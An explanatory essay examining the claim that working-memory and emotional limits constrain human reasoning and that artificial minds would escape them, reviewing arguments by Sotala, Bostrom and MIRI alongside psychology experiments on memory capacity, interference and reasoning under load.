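# Do limits of working memory and emotion bound human thought, and would an artificial mind escape them?

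## The argument and the terms it uses

Working memory is the system that keeps a small amount of information available while a person uses it to think. It holds the first half of a long sentence while someone reads the second half, or a carried digit while they add up a column of figures. A common estimate of its capacity in young adults is about four items at a time, and anxiety, stress and other emotions can take up part of that.

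Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) regard these limits as features of the human brain that a machine need not copy. They argue that an artificial mind could have a much larger working memory and no feelings to distract it, and they expect such a mind to add to knowledge faster than people can. They usually make this argument in a paragraph or two of a longer case about how far machines could surpass people, and they rarely lay it out step by step.

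### Working memory and the terms around it

Long-term memory contains what a person has learned and can recall later, such as a language or the multiplication table. Short-term memory briefly stores something just seen or heard, such as a telephone number that a person hears and repeats. Saying the number backwards takes working memory, because the person has to rearrange the digits while remembering them. Many psychologists use "short-term memory" and "working memory" as synonyms. Those who distinguish them reserve "working memory" for tasks that involve working on the stored information as well as holding it. "Working memory" became the standard term after the psychologists Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch showed in 1974 that a single store could not account for every kind of temporary memory.

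Psychologists still disagree about what working memory is. Baddeley and Hitch described it as separate stores for sounds and images, with a central controller that directs attention. Nelson Cowan sees it as the small part of long-term memory that is active at the moment, rather than a separate store, and places the tight limit on how much of that part a person can attend to at once. The disagreement matters to the argument about machines because one can imagine enlarging a store by adding space, but it is much less obvious what one would add to enlarge attention.

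The capacity of working memory is the number of chunks, or of related variables, that a person can keep in use at once. A chunk is a group of elements that a person has learned to treat as one item, such as a familiar word or a pattern of pieces on a chessboard. Someone who recognises the years 1789 and 1945 in the digits 1, 7, 8, 9, 1, 9, 4, 5 can treat them as two items instead of eight. The amount of information in four chunks therefore depends on what the person already knows.

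Items in working memory also interfere with each other, meaning that other stored items make it harder for a person to use the one they need. A common laboratory test, the n-back task, shows this well. In the 2-back version, a person sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the letter two steps earlier. In the sequence B, K, B, T, R, T, T, the right answer is "yes" at the third letter, which matches the first, and at the sixth, which matches the fourth. The right answer at the final T is "no", because the letter two steps back is R. Psychologists call that last T a lure because it matches a letter at a nearby but wrong distance. Someone who remembers only that a T appeared recently will wrongly answer "yes". To answer correctly, a person has to remember the position of each letter and update the list with every new one. Researchers can also give the task to a language model,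 since the task is just a string of letters.

Scores on the n-back task correlate only weakly or modestly with scores on other standard tests of working memory. They correlate somewhat more strongly with scores on tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on learned knowledge. In a typical one, people see a grid of shapes with one missing and choose the shape that completes the pattern.

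Emotional distraction is the loss of attention or working memory to feelings, or to emotional material unrelated to the task. A student who keeps thinking about failing an exam has less capacity left for the question on the page. The term excludes cases where a feeling changes what someone concludes without using up capacity, as when a researcher likes a theory too much to look for its faults.

People usually point to the context window as the nearest counterpart to working memory in today's AI systems. The context window is the text that a language model can draw on at one time, measured in word pieces called tokens. It includes the user's question, any documents that came with it and whatever the model has written so far. The largest context windows can hold several novels, which is an enormous advantage over four chunks if the two numbers measure the same thing.

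### Multiplying 47 by 36 in the head

Most adults can easily multiply 47 by 36 with pencil and paper. In the method taught at school, they multiply 47 by 30 and by 6, then add the results: 47 × 30 = 1,410, 47 × 6 = 282, and 1,410 + 282 = 1,692. No single step is hard, and people recall facts such as 7 × 6 = 42 from long-term memory almost at once. The calculation is harder without paper because they have to remember the other numbers while they work on each step.

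| Step | Numbers to keep at the end of the step | How many |
|---|---|---|
| 40 × 3 = 120 | 47, 36, 120 | 3 |
| 7 × 3 = 21 | 47, 36, 120, 21 | 4 |
| 120 + 21 = 141, and a zero makes 1,410 | 47, 6, 1,410 | 3 |
| 40 × 6 = 240 | 47, 6, 1,410, 240 | 4 |
| 7 × 6 = 42 | 1,410, 240, 42 | 3 |
| 240 + 42 = 282 | 1,410, 282 | 2 |
| 1,410 + 282 = 1,692 | 1,692 | 1 |

The count reaches four twice, which is about the estimated limit. It is also an underestimate, because it treats 1,410 as one chunk, when for many people it will be two, and leaves out the person's place in the procedure, which they must also remember. The number they are most at risk of forgetting is probably 1,410, because they have to hold it through three operations while producing similar numbers, which makes interference more likely.

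A person can get round this difficulty in at least two ways. One is to write down 1,410, which is an example of cognitive offloading, the use of paper, tools or other people to store or process what the mind would otherwise have to hold. Another is to notice that 47 is three less than 50. Then 50 × 36 = 1,800, 3 × 36 = 108, and 1,800 − 108 = 1,692, and the person never has to hold more than three numbers at once. Someone who knows this trick can do a sum that another person with the same working memory cannot.

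### Four premises, and two meanings of "limit"

The argument about artificial minds has four premises:

1. Working memory constrains human reasoning.
2. Emotion takes away from what working memory can do.
3. An artificial mind could lack both limits.
4. A mind that lacked them would advance knowledge faster than people can.

"Constrains" in the first premise can mean two things. A limit is a ceiling if no amount of time, practice or outside aid gets a person past it. It is a hindrance if a person can get past it but takes longer or makes more errors. In the multiplication of 47 by 36, the limit is clearly a hindrance. Clear examples of a ceiling are harder to give. The candidates are relations with so many interacting parts that nobody can take them in at once or understand them piece by piece. A mathematician who has checked every line of a long proof and still does not see why the theorem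 is true may have reached such a ceiling, or may just need more time.

The implications for an artificial mind depend on which meaning is right. If the limits of working memory only slow people down and cause mistakes, people with enough time and paper could in principle reach the same results as a mind without those limits. If working memory sets a ceiling, people will never reach some results, or will have to accept them from a machine without understanding them. The fourth premise is only about speed, so it doesn't require a ceiling. But the limits must slow actual research a lot, and the time that a better memory saves must not be lost to waiting for something else, such as the outcome of an experiment.

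Psychologists can test the first premise directly. They load people's working memory, or add variables to a problem, and measure how far performance falls. They also compare people with larger and smaller working memory capacity, and try to train capacity to see whether reasoning also improves. Most of these studies observe a person working alone for a short time without notes. They can show that memory limits impair performance under those conditions, but not that thought has a limit that no amount of time, practice or aids could remove. The useful evidence on that question comes from experts, who have had the practice, and from people who work with notes and tools.

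The argument requires that a mind with no emotion at all would reason at least as well as one that has it. Experiments in which researchers make people anxious or show them upsetting material during a task are not quite enough to show this, because anxiety could do harm in an exam even if emotion in general did more good than harm. Patients whose brain injuries have dulled their emotions provide a closer test.

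No experiment on people can settle whether an artificial mind could lack both limits. Theories of why brains have small working memories and emotions bear on the question, as do tests of language models, the most capable artificial reasoners now available for study. A language model might turn out to have emotion-like states, meaning patterns inside the model that affect its behaviour as an emotion would, whether or not the model feels anything. If so, a model could be distracted even if it felt nothing. The direct evidence on the fourth premise is what AI systems have done in research so far.

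### Who makes the argument

Kaj Sotala's *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds* (2012) gives an early and unusually complete version of the argument. Sotala, then at the University of Helsinki, surveyed ways a mind that runs on a computer might outdo a human one. He included both artificial minds built from scratch and "uploads", hypothetical copies of human minds that run as software.

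Sotala's argument about working memory starts from computer hardware. Computers gain power mainly by adding processors that work side by side, which does not always make a program faster. According to Amdahl's law, if a fraction *f* of a program's work can run side by side, *n* processors speed it up by a factor of 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*). If that fraction is 90%, a thousand processors speed the program up by a factor of 1/(0.1 + 0.0009), a little under ten. The extra processors can, however, handle a larger problem, or the same problem in more detail. Sotala suggests that for a mind this "could provide something like a greater working memory equivalent", allowing it to follow more trains of thought at once and take more into account in a decision. As support, Sotala points to the correlation between brain size and intelligence among rats, among humans and across species.

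The wording is rightly cautious, because the brain already has tens of billions of neurons working in parallel, yet its working memory holds about four chunks. How the brain uses its hardware must matter too, and brain size across species is at best indirect evidence about that.

The survey discusses emotion in two places. First, people suffer from boredom, procrastination, mental fatigue and burnout, and a mind that did not would have "a clear advantage". Operators could copy an upload while it was rested and motivated, then replace it with that copy whenever it tired. A mind built from scratch might not experience boredom at all. Second, in discussing socially motivated reasoning, Sotala cites the proposal that people evolved to hold socially useful beliefs, whether or not they are true, and that much human reasoning consists of finding respectable justifications for an initial emotional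 reaction. If this bias is strong enough, a mind without it "could be immensely more effective at reaching the correct theories".

Boredom and burnout reduce the hours a person works or the effort they put in. Motivated reasoning biases a person's conclusions, and can do so even when they have plenty of capacity to spare; a clever, well-rested advocate may be better at it than a tired one. Neither kind of effect is emotional distraction in the strict sense, so evidence that anxiety uses up working memory would not bear on either claim. In practice, the premise about emotion is several claims, and different writers have different ones in mind.

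The survey also connects computing limits with bias. When asked how much a company will grow in five years, people tend to answer an easier question, how fast it has grown so far, and leave out reasons why the growth might stop. They can consider those reasons, but it takes deliberate thought. Sotala cites a finding by the psychologists Keith Stanovich and Richard West that people of higher general intelligence are less prone to overconfidence and hindsight bias, and infers that computational limits cause at least some faults in human reasoning. This correlation is weak support for a causal claim, since more intelligent people may also have had more training in avoiding such mistakes. If the inference is right, it shows that the limits make the error harder to avoid, since by Sotala's own description people can avoid it with effort.

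Sotala presents the advantages as uncertain. Many of them depend on how easy it is to modify a mind. The survey also leaves open whether intelligence rests on a few compact principles or on many specialized tricks. If it rests on many tricks, improving on it could be slow.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of the argument about memory in chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014). He writes that human working memory holds "no more than some four or five chunks of information", and that better hardware will allow digital minds to have larger working memories. Such a mind might "intuitively grasp complex relationships that humans can only fumblingly handle via plodding calculation". AI Impacts reprints the passage in *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, a web page listing the ten advantages Bostrom expects digital minds to have.

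On its face, that last phrase describes humans who can handle the complex relationships, but slowly and awkwardly, much as most people handle 47 × 36. Readers could easily take it for a claim about a limit on what humans can think, but that follows only if intuitive grasp gives something that calculation never does, such as a sense of which problem to attack next. Bostrom does not argue for that in the passage. Bostrom also says briefly that brains, unlike microprocessors, tire after a few hours of work.

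Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, put more weight on speed than on memory. They lead the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that AI more capable than people would probably cause human extinction. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the advantages they attribute to machines include faster thought, instant copying and the ability to work around the clock. A critical review, Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, also lists "perfect memory" among them. Perfect memory most naturally means that nothing stored is ever lost, which would improve on human long-term memory but would not by itself let a mind relate more things at once.

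*How smart could a superintelligence get?*, a page of the book's online supplement, estimates how much faster a machine could think than a person. Transistors switch billions of times a second, while the fastest neurons fire about a hundred times a second, a ratio of at least ten million. Even if it took a thousand transistor operations in a row to do the work of one neural firing, a machine could still think ten thousand times faster than a person. The estimate is meant to illustrate what physics allows, not to forecast what will happen.

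Speed and memory are separate advantages, and how they combine depends on whether a small working memory only slows thought or makes some thoughts impossible. If it only slows thought, a mind with a human-sized working memory that ran ten thousand times faster than a human one would hardly be held back, except by the errors it made along the way. In that case, the argument from speed does not need the premise about working memory. If a small working memory makes some thoughts impossible, a mind limited to four chunks could not have those thoughts however fast it ran.

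MIRI's 2025 essay *The Problem* is the statement of the argument that names both memory and distraction. Soares and Yudkowsky wrote it with colleagues, separately from the book. It says that the working memory and storage of computer systems could be "vastly larger than those of the human brain", and that people are "very far from optimal on core scientific abilities, such as mental math", because evolution did not shape brains for such work. It later says that success in long and difficult projects takes a disposition to keep pursuing an objective "without getting distracted or losing motivation", and gives the example of Stockfish, a chess program that never stops trying to win.

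Mental arithmetic is an odd choice for a core scientific ability. People are bad at it, as multiplying 47 by 36 shows, but scientists long ago handed most of it over to tables, slide rules and computers, and it is hard to name a discovery now held up by poor mental arithmetic. The example proves that unaided human thought is far from the best possible, but not how much of the shortfall remains once people have their tools. Stockfish has a similar weakness as an example. It has one fixed goal and so nothing to be distracted by, whereas researchers must repeatedly decide whether what has just caught their attention is a distraction or a lead.

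An article in the magazine Skeptic holds that improving on human working memory alone "could enable some amazing feats". By contrast, Intelligence Explosion's *Plenty of Room Above Us*, a chapter of an online book, argues that machines will be superior because of their speed, size, rationality, the number of steps they can run in sequence, and their ability to edit their own workings. Its author calls this list partial, but it doesn't include working memory or emotion. So one can think that machines will far outdo people without giving these two limits a special place in the explanation.

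### Three causal factors against thousands of variables

Sotala's 2017 paper *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* gives the most detailed argument about the limits of memory. It starts from research on experts, who recognise most situations as familiar and know at once what to do. In an unfamiliar situation, an expert runs a mental simulation, imagining how the situation came about and how it would unfold under different actions. A firefighter might picture where to fasten a rescue harness and what force it would put on the person inside.

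These simulations tend to involve only about three causal factors and six transition states, or steps from one state of affairs to the next, according to a 1999 book by the psychologist Gary Klein that Sotala cites. Contemporary computer models can have thousands or tens of thousands of variables. Sotala reasons that an AI system with a larger working memory might build simulations far more detailed than a person's. The simulations could also be explicit, so that the system could inspect them, compare them with what happened and correct the part that was wrong.

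Klein's own example is Poland's change from socialism to a market economy. A professor predicted the course of the Polish economy fairly accurately using three factors (the rates of inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) and a few transitions. Less sophisticated experts could name only inflation and unemployment, built no simulation and relied mostly on their political leanings. The professor did not foresee that the government would close unproductive plants more cautiously than it had said it would. Sotala remarks that adding this caution to the next model as a fourth variable might alone improve the model considerably.

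Further evidence comes from the Good Judgment Project, a group of forecasters led by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. They took part in a contest to estimate the probability of events, such as Greece still being in the European Union on a given date. Tetlock reports their accuracy as a Brier score, which runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2, with 0.5 for random guessing. After the first year, the project's best participants, the "superforecasters", scored 0.25 and the others 0.37. A person would get 0.25 by giving the right answer a probability of about 65% every time, and 0.37 by giving it about 57%. By the end of the second year, the superforecasters had reached 0.07. They were also more accurate about events 300 days away than the others were about events 100 days away.

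A central part of the superforecasters' method was to list the many ways an event might come about and judge each one. On whether Saudi Arabia would agree to cut oil production in November 2014, one superforecaster weighed the country's large reserves against its need to fund social spending, and then against the chance that its rulers thought trying to control prices was futile. The forecaster concluded that it "felt no-ish, 80%". Sotala takes "felt no-ish" as a sign that the forecaster had more considerations than any one mental simulation could combine, and had to decide by feel. An AI system might give each consideration its own line of research and have a main process combine the results.

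The argument has some gaps. The number three comes from Klein, who by Sotala's account only speculates that working memory is the reason for it. People might instead keep their simulations short because each added step brings in more uncertainty, so a long imagined chain of events is seldom useful. The comparison is also between a person with no tools and a tool that people use. Economists and weather forecasters already work with models of thousands of variables on computers, which extend memory as paper does. To show that an artificial mind would have an advantage, one needs to show a difference between having such a model inside one's thinking and having it on a screen. Sotala hints that the difference might lie in flexibly combining very different kinds of models into one simulation, but expects that this would take considerably more memory and computing power than the models of 2017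 used.

Sotala's examples also suggest that good prediction may not depend mainly on considering more variables. The professor did well with three. The superforecasters often worked only a few hours a day on many questions, so they "probably did not consider a *vastly* larger amount of factors" than the less accurate participants. Sotala takes this as a hopeful sign that even a slightly larger simulation could bring a large gain. But the evidence fits at least as well with the view that the main skill is choosing the right three or four factors. Sotala comes close to this view elsewhere in the paper, writing that an expert has learned the smallest set of cues sufficient for a decision, and that using more data than the decision requires has no advantage.

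Some limits on prediction come from the world rather than the mind. Small errors in a weather observation grow as the forecast reaches further ahead, and many kinds of prediction need exponentially more measurements to extend their range. Long-range political forecasts are close to worthless whoever makes them. A larger working memory would not change this. Sotala accepts that such limits exist but replies that this doesn't mean people are anywhere near them. The superforecasters are good evidence for this reply, since they were human and did better than most people would have thought possible, which also makes their performance poor evidence of a ceiling.

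### Why more RAM would not mean more working memory

The inference from large computers to large working memories seems easy because computing and psychology use similar terms. A computer keeps the data it is using in random-access memory (RAM), and people keep what they are thinking about in working memory. A cheap laptop has billions of bytes of RAM, while a person's working memory holds four chunks.

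Sotala uses a thought experiment to reject the comparison. A computer runs a complete simulation of a human brain, neuron by neuron, and someone installs more RAM. The computer now has room for a bigger simulation, or for a second brain next to the first, but the simulated brain has the same neurons with the same connections. It will still lose track of 1,410 while it works out 282. To enlarge its working memory, someone would have to change the simulated brain itself.

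It is uncertain what one would have to change to increase working memory capacity. Sotala cites a hypothesis of the psychologists Nash Unsworth and Randall Engle that people differ in working memory partly because they differ in how well they tell relevant information from irrelevant. If so, capacity depends on something like the structure of brain networks and is, in Sotala's phrase, "more of a software than a hardware issue". Sotala also cites an observation by Yudkowsky that supports this view. The human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's. Evolution can enlarge a brain fairly quickly, so if size were all that mattered, getting from chimpanzees to humans would probably have taken much less time. Sotala adds in a footnote that brain size does correlate with general intelligence among people, at about 0.4 in brain-imaging studies, so hardware probably matters to some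 extent.

Bostrom makes the same concession, calling a direct comparison of working memory with RAM "misleading", but in the same sentence he calls it "clear" that superior hardware will make larger working memories possible. Both statements can be true, because hardware may be necessary for a larger working memory without being sufficient. Someone would then still have to find a design that uses the hardware to produce a larger working memory. MIRI omits this step when it claims that computer systems can have vastly larger working memory, and it lists working memory and storage capacity together as two things that computers have more of.

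People can easily make the same mistake about a context window. Its size in tokens limits how much text a language model can draw on, much as the length of a person's notes limits how much they can look up. Capacity, in the psychologists' sense, is how many items from that text the model can keep in use and relate to one another while it works out an answer. A model could have the full text of a long legal case in its window and still fail to connect four facts from different parts of it.

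## Laboratory experiments on how much people can hold and relate

Psychologists have found that people can hold about four items in mind for a few seconds and relate about four variables to one another. People reason worse when something else occupies part of their working memory, but the losses are mostly modest. Whether people make more mistakes or slow down seems to depend partly on the task and on how much time the experimenter allows.

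### Seven items or four

The best-known figure for short-term memory is seven, from George Miller's *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* (1956). Miller compared two kinds of experiment that both gave numbers near seven. In the first, a listener heard one tone at a time and identified it by number. Listeners never confused two or three different tones, rarely confused four, and often made mistakes with five or more. Miller measured their performance in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, and each doubling of the options adds another bit. However many tones there were, the listeners' answers conveyed at most about 2.5 bits, enough to distinguish about six tones. The equivalent figure was five for loudness, four for saltiness, and ten or more for the position of a pointer on a scale.

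In the second kind of experiment, people heard a list and repeated it. How much they could repeat depended mainly on the number of items, which Miller called chunks, and much less on how much information each one carried. Miller had first supposed that memory, too, might hold a fixed number of bits. People can repeat about seven decimal digits, which carry about 3.3 bits each, or 23 bits in total. If that were the limit, they could repeat 23 binary digits, at one bit each, but only two or three words drawn from a set of a thousand, at about ten bits each. They managed about nine binary digits and five words. Miller does not claim in the paper that people can think about seven things at once, and calls it a "fundamental mistake" to treat the two sevens as one limit. Miller ends the paper by suspecting that all the sevens in psychology are "only a pernicious, Pythagorean coincidence".

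Miller was more interested in how people stretch the limit. The psychologist Sidney Smith drilled himself in renaming groups of binary digits, so that 101 became 5 and 111 became 7. Smith could already repeat 12 digits between 0 and 7, and by recoding he could repeat about 40 binary digits. Volunteers who studied a recoding scheme for only five or ten minutes also improved, but by less than Miller expected. Miller thought this was because the translation has to be almost automatic, or people miss the next group while still working on the last.

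People group digits and repeat them under their breath, so a span of seven probably overstates how many separate chunks they hold. Nelson Cowan collected results from experiments that make both strategies difficult, for example by presenting items too fast to group or by having people repeat an irrelevant word. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), he concluded that the real limit is three to five chunks and that Miller had meant seven as a rough estimate. In his later article *The Magical Mystery Four*, Cowan likewise distinguishes the amount people can repeat, which varies with the task, from the underlying central store, which holds three to five meaningful items in young adults.

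People have less opportunity to group items or silently repeat them in experiments on vision. Luck and Vogel (1997), in *The capacity of visual working memory for features and conjunctions*, showed people a set of coloured squares for 0.1 seconds. After a 0.9-second blank, they showed either the same set again or one with a single colour changed. People made almost no mistakes with up to three squares and did steadily worse as the number rose from four to twelve.

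Researchers often convert such scores into a capacity with a formula from Cowan, which applies when people judge whether one particular square has changed. If a person holds *K* of the *N* squares and guesses "changed" a fraction *g* of the time when asked about the others, the proportion of real changes they report is *H* = *K*/*N* + (1 − *K*/*N*)*g*. The proportion of unchanged squares they wrongly report as changed is *F* = (1 − *K*/*N*)*g*, since only guesses produce such errors. Subtracting *F* from *H* leaves *K*/*N*, so *K* = *N*(*H* − *F*). Someone who sees eight squares, reports 70% of the changes and wrongly reports 20% of the unchanged squares has a capacity of 8 × (0.7 − 0.2) = 4.

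The formula assumes that people remember some squares and know nothing about the rest. They might instead remember something about every square, but less precisely as the number of squares grows. The estimate of four would then summarize a gradual decline in precision. In a 2022 paper, Klaus Oberauer of the University of Zurich found little support for a fixed number of items in visual working memory.

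What counts as one item is also uncertain. Luck and Vogel found that people remembered four objects with four features each as accurately as four objects with one feature each. Luria and Vogel (2011) point out that the features were very basic, such as colour and orientation, and that the result might not hold for more complex objects. *What Limits Working Memory Capacity?*, a review by Oberauer, Farrell and colleagues (2016), reports that accuracy fell in later experiments as objects gained features. People also remember fewer Chinese characters than coloured squares. Four is therefore a fair estimate for simple or very familiar things, but probably too high for complicated new ones.

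### Interactions among three, four and five variables

Someone can hold four colours in mind without relating them to each other, but reasoning usually involves relations. In *How many variables can humans process?* (2005), Graeme Halford and colleagues tested how many variables people can relate. They used statistical interactions, in which the effect of one variable depends on others. In a two-way interaction, for example, coffee might increase alertness more in the morning than in the evening. That difference might be larger after a bad night's sleep, which adds a third variable, and bad sleep might increase it more in old people than in young people, which adds a fourth. Each new variable modifies the whole earlier relationship, so it is hard to consider the variables a few at a time.

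Halford's team recruited 30 academics and graduate students in psychology and computer science because they had experience interpreting the kind of data used in the experiment. Participants looked at bar graphs of invented results on everyday topics and chose the wording that made a description fit the graph. They were significantly slower and less accurate with four-way interactions than with three-way ones, and did no better than chance with five-way interactions. The researchers concluded that a structure of four variables is at the limit of what people can process.

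According to a press release from the University of Queensland (2005), where Halford worked, participants' confidence fell along with their performance, so they seem to have known they were doing badly. Halford warned in the release that overloaded people at work might not notice the problem. They might "revert to a simplified version of the task" that leaves something out, and so make the wrong decision.

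Of these experiments, this one comes closest to finding a ceiling. The participants had relevant experience, and the graph displayed the data, so forgetting it cannot have been their main problem. With five variables, their answers showed no sign that they had understood the graph at all. However, adding a variable also made the graph larger and its description longer. If each variable has two values, a four-way interaction takes 16 bars to draw and a five-way interaction takes 32. Some of the failure with five variables may have come from having to search a crowded graph.

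### Reasoning with a second task

By 1974, psychologists had studied short-term memory at length but could not say what it was for, according to Kane, Conway and colleagues in *Variation in Working Memory Capacity as Variation in Executive Attention and Control*. If reasoning depends on working memory, it should suffer when people have to remember something else at the same time. Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch tested this that year by having people judge whether sentences such as "A follows B" correctly described a pair of letters while keeping a list of digits in memory.

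Most people can barely repeat eight digits, so if reasoning used the same store as the digits, it should have broken down when people had to hold eight in mind. By Baddeley's later account of this work, people took up to about 50% longer to answer the reasoning questions as the list grew to eight digits, but their error rate stayed at about 5%.

De Neys (2006), in *Dual Processing in Reasoning*, instead found that accuracy fell. The study tested 308 psychology students on eight syllogisms, short arguments in which a conclusion either follows from two statements or does not. Logic and belief supported the same answer in four syllogisms and conflicted in the other four. For instance, "all mammals can walk" and "whales are mammals" together imply that whales can walk, which people know is false.

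Before each problem, some students saw a pattern of dots in a three-by-three grid for 0.85 seconds and had to reproduce it after answering. A heavy load was four scattered dots, and a light load was three dots in a row. The load made no difference when logic and belief agreed. When they conflicted, the heavy load lowered scores by 13% among students with high working memory capacity, 16% among those with medium capacity and 22% among those with low capacity, although the differences between the groups could have been due to chance. There were only four such problems, so the drop was less than one extra mistake per student. Students under the heavy load placed about 89% of the dots correctly, so they had not ignored the dot task.

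A load made people slow in one experiment and wrong in the other, probably because the syllogisms had a tempting wrong answer. Someone judging "A follows B" has no prior opinion about the letters and has to work the answer out, however long it takes. But someone thinking about whales already has an answer that feels right and can give it without finishing the logic. The students may also have hurried, since they had to remember a dot pattern until they answered. We can't tell from the scores whether those who made mistakes would have got the problems right with more time.

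In later experiments, reported in *Fast logic?*, Bago and De Neys asked people for an immediate answer and then let them think for longer before giving a final one. They used tight deadlines and a memory load to keep the first answer intuitive. According to the British Psychological Society's account, people who reached the logical answer had usually found it at once, and slow thinking seldom corrected a wrong first answer. If so, working memory matters less to simple logic problems than the 2006 experiment suggested, and people given more time won't necessarily use it to find their mistakes.

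### Lures in the n-back task

The n-back task requires people to hold items in memory and reject misleading ones, and these two demands cause different kinds of error. In *Working Memory, Attention Control, and the N-Back Task*, Kane, Conway and colleagues (2007) gave 132 students both the 2-back and 3-back versions. A new letter appeared every three seconds, and one letter in six was a match. Some of the other letters were lures, which repeated a letter that had appeared one step too recently to count as a match. The researchers also examined matches that came immediately after a lure.

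| Letter in the 3-back task | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No match, ordinary | 75% |
| No match, lure | 64% |
| Match, ordinary | 68% |
| Match, immediately after a lure | 62% |

When a letter did not match, lures had a very large effect on performance by the usual statistical measure, while moving from 2-back to 3-back had a small one. For real matches, the distance mattered more than lures. The students missed more matches in the 3-back task than in the 2-back task, and lures made a small difference only in the 3-back task.

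These are poor scores. Five letters in six were not matches, so someone who pressed "no" every time would have been right 83% of the time, which is better than the students did on the 3-back task. Yet the task requires people to remember only three letters at any moment, fewer than the usual estimate of capacity. The hard part is updating the letters' positions and rejecting the lures. The fixed pace makes this harder, because a student who needed five seconds to be sure could not take them, so any slowness led to mistakes.

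### Decay, a shared resource or interference

Psychologists have three main explanations of why working memory is limited. The first is decay, in which memories fade within seconds unless people refresh them, and people can refresh only so many before the rest are gone. The second is a limited resource, usually attention, that all the items must share, so each gets less as their number grows. The third is interference, in which the items damage one another.

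Interference can work in several ways. People may retrieve the wrong item because the cues for two items are similar. If the brain stores items as patterns of activity across the same cells, adding one pattern to another also distorts both.

Oberauer and colleagues compared the three explanations with decades of findings. Those in the table do most to separate them.

| Finding | Decay | Shared resource | Interference |
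|---|---|---|---|
| The limit appears even with no delay before the test | Conflicts | Predicts | Predicts |
| Two colours and two orientations are easier to remember than four colours | Conflicts | Conflicts | Predicts |
| A longer distraction does more harm only if its content keeps changing | Conflicts | Conflicts | Predicts |
| Pauses in the distracting task help memory | Can explain | Conflicts | Can explain |
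| Very different items, such as spoken digits and colours, still impair each other | Can explain | Predicts | No good explanation yet |

Of the proposed explanations for the limit on working memory, decay over time has the weakest support. In one experiment, people saw coloured squares for a second, and then a test square replaced one of them either immediately or after another second. Their estimated capacity was the same either way, even though the immediate test left no time for memories to fade. Memory for lists of letters also stayed level over delays of ten seconds or more, even when a distracting task kept people from silently repeating the letters or turning their attention back to them.

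The experiments on distraction also count against a shared resource. People tried to remember letters while reading words aloud between them. Reading a word once impaired their memory somewhat. Repeating the same word four times was no worse, but reading three different words was. If reading aloud did harm by taking up time or attention, repetition should have added to the harm. The result makes sense if each new word leaves a trace that interferes with memory for the letters.

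Interference also has difficulty explaining the last row of the table. Spoken digits and patches of colour seem to share nothing that could get mixed up, yet people remember each less well when they have to hold both. Oberauer and colleagues still judge interference the most promising explanation, either alone or combined with a small general resource, which might be a focus of attention that holds only one item at a time.

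Supporters of decay have not accepted this. Barrouillet and Camos (2014), in *On the proper reading of the TBRS model*, defended a theory in which attention switches rapidly between the task at hand and refreshing memories that would otherwise fade. On this theory, memory depends on the proportion of time that the distracting task takes up, so a longer delay need not do any harm if that proportion stays the same. Oberauer and colleagues reply that if a demanding task makes memory worse, refreshing must be failing to keep up. The losses should then grow the longer the task lasts, but in the experiments they did not grow. This reply seems logically right unless something other than decay causes the loss, in which case the theory has lost its main evidence.

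*The effect of processing load on loss of information from short-term memory* (2018) raises a more practical objection. Most of the work in the review used visual material or tasks that interleave memory with other work, while short-term memory for simple word lists, where decay was first proposed, had received little recent study. *A Computational Model of Working Memory Integrating Time-Based Decay and Interference* (2018) observes that those who believe in decay do not deny that interference exists, so the dispute is only about whether decay exists as well.

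In two more recent experiments, reported in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people word lists of different lengths and tested them on one word at random. Longer lists produced more errors, but most of the extra errors were other words from the same list, so people still had the words but had lost track of which one went where. Oberauer inferred that capacity limits the temporary links between words and their positions, not memory for the words themselves. Cowan (2022), in *Item-Position Binding Capacity Limits and Word Limits in Working Memory*, reanalysed the same data and argued that there is a limit on the words too. Both readings fit the n-back results, where students recognised a letter but not its place in the sequence.

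How to enlarge a working memory depends on which of these explanations is right. If the limit came from decay, a mind that refreshed its memories faster would hold more. If it came from a shared resource, the mind would need more of that resource. If it comes mainly from interference, extra capacity helps little unless the mind can also keep new items distinct from old ones. Ordinary computer memory does this easily because every item has its own address. A mind that stored its thoughts as overlapping patterns would still have interference, though a bigger mind might have less of it.

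### Brief displays, unfamiliar lists and no paper

Most of these experiments used random letters, digits, dots or colours and allowed no notes. Researchers chose this design because familiar material would have let people form larger chunks, and notes would have let them copy the items instead of remembering them. The results therefore cannot show how much a small working memory hinders a scientist, who knows the subject well and writes things down.

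People can get around even the limit Halford found by using paper. A two-way interaction is a difference between two differences, such as the effect of coffee in the morning minus its effect in the evening. A three-way interaction is the difference between two of those, and so on. Working out a five-way interaction from 32 bars therefore takes 31 subtractions (16, then 8, 4, 2 and 1), each involving only two numbers. Most people who can read a bar graph could finish in a quarter of an hour and say whether the final difference was positive or negative. They might still have no feeling for how the five variables combine. They could report the result without it, but perhaps not guess what causes it.

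## Differences between people, and attempts to train working memory

People who do well on tests of working memory usually do well on tests of reasoning too. If their larger working memory is the reason, enlarging working memory should make people reason better. Psychologists have tried to enlarge it through weeks of practice at memory tasks. Participants became much better at the tasks they practised, but in the trials with the best controls their reasoning did not improve.

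### Estimates from 0.48 to 0.90

Psychologists often compare people's working memories with span tests, which require a person to remember items while doing something else. In one of these tests, the person judges whether a figure is symmetrical, then sees a red square somewhere in a four-by-four grid. After three to six rounds of this, the person recalls the positions of the squares in order. Researchers then calculate how closely the scores correlate with scores on a reasoning test. A correlation of 0 means one score doesn't help predict the other, and a correlation of 1 means it predicts the other exactly.

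Kyllonen and Christal (1990), in *Reasoning ability is (little more than) working-memory capacity?*, found correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 between reasoning ability and working-memory capacity in four samples totaling 2,144 people. Scientific American's *Working Memory and Fluid Reasoning* describes one of their memory tasks. People saw three letters, such as H, N and C, and then an instruction such as "add 4", which makes the answer L, R, G. Counting four letters along the alphabet is easy, but a person has to remember the L while working out the R, and both while working out the G.

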